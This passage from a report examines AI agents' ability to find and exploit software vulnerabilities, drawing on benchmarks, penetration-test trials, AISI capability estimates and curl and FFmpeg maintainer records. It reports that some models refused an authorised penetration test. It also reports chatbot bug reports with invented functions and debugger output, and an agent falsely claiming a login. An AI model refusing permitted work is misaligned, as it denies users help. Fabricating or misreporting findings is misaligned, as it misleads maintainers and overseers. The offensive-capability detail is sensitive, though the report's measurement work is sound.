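Models may also have been trained on some of the answers, since every flaw in the benchmark is public. Wang and colleagues compared each model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.9% on the older flaws and 12.5% on the newer ones, while GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the newer groups contained only 88 to 142 flaws, too few to rule out a modest advantage from memory. The check is also impossible for a model whose training data runs past April 2025,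 because the benchmark contains no newer flaws.

### Zero-days found along the way

Some of the agents' failed attempts revealed other flaws. In 759 cases across 60 projects, an input missed the described flaw but crashed the fixed version of the program. Of these inputs, 35 also crashed the latest version. After removing repeats and studying the causes, the researchers counted nine zero-days, which had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days. They also found 18 cases in which the developers' original patch was incomplete.

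The researchers then gave agents only the code of 431 projects, containing 1,748 programs to test, and asked them to find any vulnerability. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes from seven zero-days. GPT-5, reasoning at length, produced 56 crashes from 22 zero-days. Four of the zero-days were common to both models, so these runs added 25, bringing the total to 34. Maintainers had patched ten of them when the researchers wrote.

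Wang and colleagues treat the benchmark score as a "reliable proxy" for real-world ability because GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 both on the known flaws and in the open-ended search. This is plausible, but with only two models, the rankings on the two tests would match half the time by chance. GPT-5 also found only about one zero-day per 80 programs, though OSS-Fuzz was already testing all of these projects. The zero-days are better evidence than the scores that the models were not just reproducing known answers, since nobody had published these flaws. But CyberGym covers only memory errors, so it does not show how well models find website flaws like those XBOW found.

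### Browsers, kernels and programs without source code

As agents solved more of CyberGym, researchers turned to harder software. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEC-bench Pro* that CyberGym gives agents too much help. Its descriptions can name the faulty function, and its fuzzing harnesses accept a file of bytes that an agent can keep changing until the program crashes. They also think its grading can be too strict, since it rejects an input that reaches the right flaw by a route the developers' patch missed.

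Their benchmark contains 344 known flaws: 103 in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript), 104 in SpiderMonkey (Firefox's equivalent) and 137 in the Linux kernel. Each target has millions of lines of code. To trigger a flaw in V8, an agent typically has to write a JavaScript program that puts the engine into a particular internal state, for example by making it optimise some code under a false assumption. A language model then compares how the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions behave and decides whether the agent triggered the right flaw. When the researchers checked the inputs the model had accepted, 99.1% did trigger the right flaw.

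The best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 58% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 often ran out of time but solved most of the tasks it finished, so a longer time limit might have raised its score. Contamination is possible here too, because the flaws came from published reports. But the project uncovered two zero-days in V8, one of which earned a $20,000 bounty from Google.

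In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, an overlapping group of researchers (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) tested agents without giving them source code. Most commercial software reaches its users only as machine code, which a tool called a decompiler can make readable, but without much of the original structure. The tests covered 20 components of Windows services, which run with high privileges but accept requests from ordinary programs. In a typical flaw, two requests arrive at almost the same moment, and one releases a piece of memory just before the other writes to it.

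This test covered both finding vulnerabilities and proving them. The researchers' own agent, SLYP, found all 64 vulnerable functions in the benchmark. Codex found 61 and Anthropic's Claude Code found 49, while the best conventional static analyser found at most 35 and raised many false alarms. Proving the flaws was harder. SLYP produced a debugger-confirmed crash in 67.5% of cases, while Codex and Claude Code produced none with their default tools. Both became competitive once the researchers gave them SLYP's tools for examining and debugging Windows programs.

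SLYP has also found 39 zero-days in Windows services and drivers. Microsoft has paid $203,000 for the findings, and 23 have received CVEs. Agents evidently no longer needed source code for this kind of work, though they still needed suitable tools.

AI systems still needed some help from people. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, used general-purpose models to search the Linux and Apple kernels, Windows drivers, device firmware and web applications. In Linux alone, their methods produced around 200 distinct crashes, and more than 20 of the bugs have received CVEs. The agents did best when the researchers divided the work into steps: survey the program, choose where to look, suggest a flaw, then test the suggestion. In one attempt to exploit a Linux flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 was stuck for two days until a human expert found a workaround. Stronger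 models have come out since, so agents may no longer get stuck in the same places.

### Ten professionals on a university network

These benchmarks mostly compare agents with one another. A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner authorises to find its weaknesses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared several agents with ten security professionals on the same live target, a large research university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines.

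The researchers, most of them at Stanford, paid each professional tester $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. The testers had ordinary student accounts and could use the network for four days. The agents worked from the same kind of virtual machine as the testers. The researchers also built an agent, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises the work and can start several helpers at once, each with instructions written for its task. A separate component checks findings before ARTEMIS submits them. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

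Each valid finding earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus complexity points for how hard the flaw was to find and exploit. A tester who exploited a flaw gained points for doing so, while one who only confirmed it lost a few. The table shows selected results from the 15 testers that submitted findings.

| Place | Tester | Valid findings | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
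| 1 | Best professional | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 of 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The scoring gave extra points for complexity, which is unusual because penetration testers normally favour flaws that are easy to exploit. Those points did not produce this result, since ARTEMIS would still have come second on severity alone. It would have come third on complexity alone. The margins were small enough that one more serious finding could have moved the third-placed tester ahead of ARTEMIS, and each version of ARTEMIS ran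 only once.

GPT-5 took three different places depending on the software around it. It scored 19.4 in CyAgent, an older research agent, and 53.2 in ARTEMIS. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, it scored 45.9% in CyAgent and 48.6% in ARTEMIS, which the researchers regard as no real difference. The short puzzles did not show how much ARTEMIS improved results on a large network, where an agent has to keep track of many machines for hours. Three other agents found nothing. One got stuck early, and the models in the other two refused the task, although the same models did not refuse in ARTEMIS.

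The professionals made far fewer false reports, and eight of the ten made none. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server had answered "200 OK". The server had sent it back to the login page, which anyone looking at a screen would have noticed. Eight of the professionals took control of a Windows machine through a graphical web page that ARTEMIS handled badly. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the human testers got into. Modern browsers would not load its outdated web page, and the agents reached it from the command line.

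Lin and colleagues put the cost of an agent at $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the $18 version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour. Both agent figures cover only the fees for using the models, not the time of the team member who watched each agent throughout.

The trial was also easier than a real attack because the university's IT staff knew about it and allowed suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The professionals had much less time than the one or two weeks that most penetration tests take. The study therefore shows that in 2025 an agent could compete with professionals in a short test on one network with relaxed defenses. It doesn't show how quickly agents reached that level. To measure that, evaluators need to test models from different dates.

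### Measuring ability in hours of human work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, rates them by how long a human expert would need for the same work. Its tasks ask a model to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked them to estimate times for the rest. From these times it calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

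In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Doubling every eight months multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. The two estimates cover much of the same period, so the later one is partly a correction of the earlier one.

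Excluding any single model changes the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range doesn't account for other sources of error, such as experts who were unusually fast or slow. Estimates for the long tasks are the least certain, because only six tasks take eight hours or more and AISI timed few people on them.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether growth had sped up again or these two models were exceptions. It also could not measure them well, since Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, on every attempt.

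AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but it lowers them. Without it, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that in a study by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Time horizons in that study doubled every 5.7 months, so the larger budget, which a determined attacker can choose, added the equivalent of about ten months of progress.

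The estimates from different groups are fairly close. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures the length of general software tasks. These studies test many of the same models, so they are not fully independent, but they use different tasks and none suggests slow growth. The success rate on AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks also rose, from less than 10% to about half in the two years to late 2025, according to Computer Weekly.

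AISI has since moved to larger tests called cyber ranges, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that requires 32 steps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports on a network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards against misuse switched off, both models named in the title broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

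A pass/fail test can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. The security company Irregular found a smaller difference when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on ten long attack scenarios, with average success rates of 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra. On shorter tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports rates of 85% and 100%, so these tasks also can't measure further improvement.

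All these measures show rapid growth, but most combine finding a weakness with exploiting it, or supply the weakness at the start. As of June 2026, the best models had saturated every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code. The growth in discovery alone is therefore harder to quantify. Epoch AI suspects that models were already good at discovery before Mythos Preview, and that the larger advance in 2026 was in exploitation.

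### How soon anyone can download the same ability

Closed models have the highest scores. People can use them only through the developer's service, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. But anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from October 2026 that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI compared the models on an index that combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit-building, and looked up when closed models had first reached GLM-5.3's level.

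AISI had measured a similar delay on its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The Lyptus study found 5.7 months. The three estimates overlap, so they don't show whether the gap is still narrowing, but about half a year seems a reasonable figure.

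At AISI's pre-Mythos rate of growth, the time horizon grows about two and a half times in six or seven months. The gap can be even wider on difficult tasks. GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.3, solved about 4% of the tasks in SEC-bench Pro (13 of 344), while GPT-5.5 solved 58%, although the two ran in different agents. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) nevertheless reports that GLM-5.3 came close to American models. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a help to defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, but acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model once they could download it.

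## Records from the receiving end: maintainers' reports and vulnerability statistics

Maintainers' records are a useful check on the results published by the people who build these systems, who mostly choose which results to publish. Maintainers can't choose which reports they receive, and they lose time on every wrong one. Their records can also be biased, since an overworked volunteer is more likely to complain about a bad report than to publicise a good one. But Daniel Stenberg, who created the download tool curl and still leads it, has both condemned and praised AI-assisted reports over the years, and has published figures.

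### Reports of functions that did not exist

curl has many billions of installations. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, calls its code some of the most widely audited in the world. For years the project ran a bug bounty, because finding a flaw by hand took so much time that people needed a reason to try.

In 2024 and 2025, people began sending chatbot-written reports to curl. Stenberg analyzes one in his slides. The report named a nonexistent function as the source of the problem and described a crash that does not happen. Its evidence was an invented debugger session, including invented register contents (the numbers a processor is working with at a given moment). The sender had evidently never run anything. Naptime's automatic crash check would have discarded such a report at once, but a maintainer had to discard this one.

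Stenberg calls these reports slop. They were polite, confident and well formatted, so he could not dismiss them at a glance. He describes the strain of writing "This isn't real" many times a day. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk "grew really intense during 2025 and early 2026". Anyone who followed only this part of curl's story would have concluded that language models were useless for finding vulnerabilities.

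### Joshua Rogers's list

In autumn 2025, while junk reports were still arriving, the Australian security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a very long list of possible mistakes. Elektroniktidningen's *AI slop?* describes his tools as scanners based on language models, which combine the older method of static analysis with a model that reads the code. Willison's *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports* quotes Stenberg's first reaction: "truly awesome findings". Most were small bugs, and Stenberg thought one or two might be security flaws. He had already made 22 fixes and had more than twice as many items left to read.

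The length of the list was surprising because curl's developers already used CodeQL and OSS-Fuzz and fixed everything those tools reported. ZeroPath, which makes one of the scanners Rogers used, quotes a curl developer who was surprised that the tool could suddenly produce over 200 new potential problems.

Stenberg (2025), in *A new breed of analyzers*, reports that the team merged about 50 separate fixes from this first list, around a quarter of it. The rest included some false positives and many minor issues that the team disagreed with or did not think worth changing. The false-positive rate was therefore well below 75%, though Stenberg does not give a figure.

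He considers the new tools a fourth stage in curl's history, after earlier code analysers and the fuzzing that began in the mid-2010s, because they connect separate facts better. His slides list what they can do that older tools could not. They can detect when a function does not do what the comment above it says. They can draw on the rules of the internet protocols that curl uses. They can also examine code written for a type of computer that the person running the scan does not own, since they do not need to compile it.

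More lists followed. ZeroPath, which has a commercial interest in the figure, counts around 170 fixes, but its breakdown (20 changes from Rogers and about 130 more from curl's team) adds up to only about 150. According to Stenberg's *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026), by May 2026 the systems from AISLE and ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had together led to 200 to 300 fixes over eight to ten months. He thought a dozen or more of the findings had become CVEs. At that rate, roughly one fix in twenty was for a vulnerability and the rest were for ordinary bugs.

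These scans and the invented reports overlapped in time, and language models produced both. Rogers had tools that read the whole codebase and knew enough to give the developers a list of possible bugs to judge, whereas the bounty hunters presented guesses as proven vulnerabilities.

### After the bounty

On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and left HackerOne. It took reports through GitHub for a few weeks, found GitHub inadequate, and returned to HackerOne in March. Stenberg writes that slop has not been a problem since then. Nearly all reports still showed signs of AI use, but they now described real code.

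curl had ended its bounty at about the same time as better models came out, and HackerOne's Tony Lee dates the surge on his platform to the same February. curl's experience alone cannot show how much each change contributed. Without a bounty, people had less reason to submit guesses, which could explain why the junk disappeared. The end of payments can hardly explain why the number of good reports rose, since the people submitting them were no longer paid.

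In May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. The reports were long and detailed. Stenberg added that his wife had voiced concerns about his working hours for the first time.

In *Daniel's week*, his weekly email, Stenberg wrote on 11 April 2026 that he had received seven reports and confirmed one. Many of the others described what he calls "just bugs", and several recent reports had found only unclear documentation. A week later he confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then decided it was a bug, which left six. On 5 June thirteen vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, already a record for curl, and on 12 June there were eighteen. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl would make its October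 release a few weeks early because one of the 22 was a rather significant flaw.

### How many reports were right

The table sets out what curl's developers made of three groups of findings.

| Findings | Number | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers's first list, autumn 2025 | Over 200 | One or two suspected | About 50 fixes in all | About three-quarters, including issues too minor to fix |
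| Reports from the public, 2026 | More than one a day by May | 15–16% | About 43% | About 40% |
| OSS-Scanner, 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

The 15–16% figure comes from daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of Stenberg's post, and the 43% figure from Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). He gave them at different times, so the remaining 40% is only a rough estimate. It also isn't a slop rate, since it presumably includes accurate descriptions of intentional curl behavior and duplicates, which have become common because several people run the same tools on the same code.

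The share of reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, about where it was before junk reports drove it down. Because there were many more reports than in the days of manual searching, the same share meant many more vulnerabilities. At one report a day, 15% comes to about 55 vulnerabilities a year, and Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 CVEs in 2026, more than in any earlier year.

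OSS-Scanner, an AI scanning tool, was better than the public at finding real mistakes but worse at identifying which ones mattered. More than nine in ten of its findings were bugs or vulnerabilities, but curl's developers thought it labelled them vulnerabilities far too readily. One finding recommended replacing curl's correct code with a version that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. In June, a Trail of Bits engineer spent a week on curl, apparently using OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. By the end of the following week, the curl team had confirmed one as a vulnerability.

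Stenberg's explanation is that AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context. Telling a bug from a vulnerability requires knowing what an attacker controls and what curl guarantees its users. No sanitizer can test for this, and it is sometimes hard for people too, as Stenberg's own change of mind in April shows.

Each good report takes maintainers hours or days to assess, although the fix is usually quick. A detailed report takes longer to assess than a bad one. The reports rarely include a fix, even though the AI tools can write one. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, an engineer would need about 1,780 hours to read them, which the company prices at $128,000.

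### FFmpeg and the 1995 game

The volunteers behind FFmpeg, the multimedia project, complained more loudly. On 8 August 2025, Niedermayer (2025) told his fellow developers in *fuzzer and security issues* that OSS-Fuzz had 17 open security vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, some of which already had fixes, and 57 open issues of all kinds. He added that new ones were arriving faster and that some reports, such as those from Big Sleep, were now fully AI-generated. This security work was one reason version 8.0 was late.

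The dispute became public that autumn over one report. Big Sleep had found a bug in FFmpeg's decoder for Smush, a video format from the game company LucasArts. FFmpeg's developers pointed out that the code affected the first 10 to 20 frames of Rebel Assault II, a game from 1995. They called the report "CVE slop", according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, and asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar corporations to run AI on people's hobby code and expect volunteers to fix what it found. Google's 90-day deadline and its new practice of naming the affected product within about a week added to their annoyance.

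The word "slop" was misleading here, because the bug was real and FFmpeg's developers patched it. Stenberg, by contrast, was receiving reports about functions that did not exist.

The age of the game also matters less than it seems. An attacker chooses the file, and can send one in a format nobody has used for thirty years to any program whose copy of FFmpeg still includes the decoder. The old document format in Evince posed the same problem. Browsers, YouTube and the video player VLC all use FFmpeg, though a program can leave out decoders it does not need. The usual argument for a deadline applies to such a flaw too. An expert had also checked Big Sleep's reports before Google sent them.

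None of this resolves the complaint about unpaid work. Google earns money from products that depend on FFmpeg, and its agent could produce reports much faster than a handful of volunteers could handle them. Even a correct report about an obscure decoder can take up an evening that a developer would have spent on a more dangerous flaw. FFmpeg's developers objected that volunteers had to do the repairs, and that objection grows stronger as the agents improve.

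### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

In 2026, GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried a different division of labour in a pilot called Codename MDASH. The pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes the steps in a trial by Microsoft and GitHub to suggest fixes to open-source maintainers. A Microsoft model, MAI Cyber, scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out how to fix it, which took about two days per project. They did both before writing privately to the maintainers. The projects were the image editor ImageMagick, the networking library Netty,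 AutoGPT, Caddy, Express and FastMCP.

By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in an official release. One of Netty's maintainers said the bottleneck was now the limited time people had to fix vulnerabilities, rather than finding them. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour.

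If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one raw finding in twenty became a report. The filtering also removed repeats, so this fraction is not a false-positive rate. A company's count can depend heavily on the stage at which it counts. Microsoft could have announced thousands of findings, 99 reports, 55 fixes or 14 released fixes, all from the same scan.

The projects were not a random sample, because they already received money from a GitHub fund for open-source security and their maintainers had agreed to take part. Microsoft also had a reason to present the pilot well, since it announced a new version of its security model at the same time. Still, the pilot took only two days of expert time per project, and the experts' work on fixes partly addresses FFmpeg's complaint.

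Microsoft used the same system on the Linux kernel, leading to 59 bug reports, 38 merged fixes and 33 CVEs, according to Zhang's *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (2026). For eight of the flaws, the researchers also demonstrated exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

### Google's count of vulnerabilities

Maintainers see one project at a time, but *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), covers published vulnerabilities as a whole from January 2025 to August 2026. GTIG counted 5,045 new CVEs in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, as Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*.

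AI does not explain all of this increase. A few suppliers, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, account for many of the disclosures, according to Greig (2026) in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Greig also cites US government figures showing that yearly CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and for most of that time AI agents were not finding vulnerabilities. Some projects have also automated the assignment of CVE numbers. About 5,000 of the CVEs from the first eight months of 2026 mention the Linux kernel, and GTIG did not see attackers use any of them as a zero-day, according to Antipov (2026) in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*.

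CVE records have no standard label for AI involvement, so GTIG had to identify the vulnerabilities that AI had "likely" discovered before comparing them with the rest. It put every vulnerability without a recognisable sign of AI involvement in the comparison group.

| | Likely found by AI | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Can let an attacker run code remotely | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |

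These are GTIG's own risk ratings, which differ from the usual severity scores. High-risk flaws made up only 3 or 4% of either group, so the groups differ mainly in their shares of low- and medium-risk flaws.

The table and Stenberg's statement that new findings in curl tend to be less serious can both be right. GTIG thinks its result largely reflects where researchers send their agents, since a company that pays for a long search will choose important software and the parts of it that are exposed to attackers. Publicity may also contribute, because a company is more likely to advertise its AI's role in a serious find than in a trivial one. By contrast, anyone with a subscription can search the same curl code that others searched last month. GTIG's figures therefore show that AI systems find many serious flaws, but not that they are more likely than people to find a serious flaw in the same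 code.

Sorting mistakes probably have the opposite effect. If many vulnerabilities found by AI show no sign of it, they end up in the comparison group and make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Attackers also used more vulnerabilities, though far fewer than researchers disclosed. GTIG recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, about one in every 431 disclosed, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that the monthly average rose from 10.5 to 18, while the average for exploited zero-days rose only from eight to 11. August had 22 exploited zero-days, and without that month the 2026 average would have been between nine and ten, only slightly above the 2025 average.

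So most of the growth came from flaws that were already public. GTIG suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements, which is easier than finding a new flaw. It also describes one case in which an AI agent from Hacktron AI found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let outsiders run commands without logging in. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more were doing so within a week. GTIG calls such cases an early indicator and does not yet see a trend.

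High-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August but stayed at about 3% of all disclosures. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that GTIG attributes the increase to more suppliers being affected and some publishing many flaws at once.

### Why the counts are hard to compare

Credit lines are a poor guide to how much AI was involved. curl's history credits Rogers's findings to "Joshua's sarif data" (SARIF is a file format for code analysers' results), so a later search for "AI" could easily miss them. OpenSSL names people and organisations but not their tools. Stenberg recognises AI from the way people phrase their reports, but this can mislead. A researcher may find a flaw with an agent and describe it in their own words, or find it by hand and ask a chatbot to improve the English.

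Other finds never get a CVE number. By 2023 GitHub had reported over 1,000 vulnerabilities, about twice its number of CVEs. A flaw that developers fix before any release does not need a number, because no user had it. Big Sleep's first SQLite flaw, one of the best-documented AI finds of 2024, was fixed before release and so did not need one. Cloud companies also often repair their own services without requesting a CVE, so a list of CVEs will miss much of what AI finds there.

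Projects also differ in what they count as a vulnerability. More than half of Microsoft's Linux reports led to CVEs, compared with about one in six of the public's reports to curl. Microsoft's reports were probably better, but Linux also assigns CVE numbers much more freely. Standards can change within a project too. Stenberg says curl has raised its requirements for calling something a vulnerability, so its confirmed rate in late 2026 will be lower than it would have been under the old standard.

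Every total of bugs found depends partly on how much effort went into the search. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* keeps a running count for an initiative covering 70 codebases, with 2,036 potential bugs reported, 1,357 confirmed and 466 fixes merged. Confirming two-thirds of the reports is a good result, but the total would have been smaller if the same model had been used on 35 codebases. When a count doubles, the models may have improved, more people may have started using them, or the same people may have spent more on each search.

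Bug counts can also fall while the models improve. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found about twenty bugs in curl in spring 2026, with hardly any false positives, but earlier and presumably weaker tools had led to more fixes. Stenberg considers this natural because the first tools had more and easier bugs to find. The reports of 2026 may therefore include a one-time backlog. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, is unsure whether the high volumes will last or are a temporary surge as people try new models on old code. Stenberg expects the flow of reports to slow eventually, but only after the load on maintainers has grown further.

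## From finding a flaw to attacking with it

The systems of 2024 and 2025 were used mostly for defense. Google and AISLE reported the flaws they found to the developers, DARPA gave more points for patching a flaw than for proving it existed, and XBOW tested websites whose owners had invited outsiders to test them. An attacker with the same system could have found the same flaws without reporting them.

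But an attack needs more than a flaw, and the systems of those years differed in how much of the rest they showed.

### How close the milestones came to an attack

A crash is not yet an exploit, and people often can't tell whether they can turn one into the other until they try.

Defenders also tend to work in easier conditions. They have the source code, they can build the program with a sanitizer, and they can restart it as often as they like. Someone attacking a commercial product may have only the machine code, and a failed attack may crash the program and alert the victim. The difference is smaller for open-source software, which attackers can download and build themselves.

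The rest of an attack has little to do with the flaw. The attacker has to find an organisation that runs the vulnerable software and get the malicious input to it. Then they have to keep their access after a restart or a password change (this is called persistence) and hide what they are doing.

| Milestone | What the system showed | What an attacker would still have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep and SQLite, 2024 | It triggered the flaw in a debugging build, and people judged the flaw likely exploitable | An exploit for the ordinary build, and a victim whose program passes outsiders' queries to SQLite |
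| DARPA's final, 2025 | Seven systems together triggered 54 planted flaws and patched 43 | Exploits, which earned no points, and victims running the software |
| XBOW, 2025 | It showed that its flaws worked on live websites | A way to use them against real visitors or data without the owner noticing |

XBOW came closest to attacking with the flaws it found. But hackbots mostly found cross-site scripting flaws, and to harm anyone with one, an attacker would still have had to lure a user to the malicious address. ARTEMIS, the agent that competed with professional testers, broke into a server on a live university network, but the defences were relaxed for that trial.

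By the end of 2025, the public record showed that agents could find and trigger flaws in real software, but it contained much less evidence about whether they could write exploits for well-protected programs.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In early 2026, AI systems still seemed mostly unable to turn the flaws they found into attacks. Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine. When Anthropic asked the model to exploit them, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic called the exploits "crude" because they worked only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's protections. The most important of these was the sandbox, which confines a web page's code so that a hijacked page cannot reach the rest of the computer.

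*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 7 April 2026) reports results for Anthropic's next model on the same flaws. Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit 181 times. In 29 more attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, which is a major step towards an exploit.

*Firefox 147*, a summary of the set-up, explains that the test supplied the model with known flaws, in the form of 50 kinds of crash that Opus 4.6 had found, along with the JavaScript engine on its own. Anthropic ran five trials for each kind of crash, 250 in total, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of them (72%). Nearly all the successful runs relied on the same two bugs, so the figure counts successful runs, not different exploits. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version of Firefox, and this test also ran without the sandbox.

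The older model also had the crashes and also faced no sandbox, so none of this explains the difference between the two models. The older model's attempts came from less controlled testing, but that can hardly account for a rise from about 1% or less to 72%. The result fits Epoch AI's suspicion that the larger advance of 2026 was in exploitation.

A second comparison covers more software and better shows how wide the gap still was. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects. They graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 produced well over two hundred crashes at the two lowest levels, one at level 3 and none at level 5. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level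 5, all in fully patched software. Those ten were fewer than one in fifty of the model's crashes.

The individual cases are just as mixed. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and wrote an exploit that gives an outsider full control of some file servers without a password. The exploit was unusually easy to write because the standard protections did not cover that code. In Linux, the model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. When it started with an ordinary account on the machine, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws.

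Carlini and colleagues distinguish protections that are hard barriers from those that only make an exploit tedious to write. A model that can keep working through tedious steps weakens the second kind much more.

They also report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. If that is typical, it matters more than any score, because few people can write such exploits. But they do not say how often it happened. The costs they give are for searches. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings, the worst of which let an outsider crash any machine running it that answers over the network. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

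Critics objected that the Firefox exploits were not tested against the browser's sandbox, a limitation Anthropic had disclosed in a footnote. They also disputed that the FreeBSD exploit was autonomous, citing a transcript that shows substantial human guidance. Carlini and colleagues say nobody helped after the first request, but they mention an outside company that exploited the same flaw using Opus 4.6 with human guidance, so the two sides may be describing different runs. Mozilla, which had used the model itself, said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. That is a fair correction to the more excited headlines, but there are very few elite researchers, and they never examine most software.

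### Project Glasswing's counts

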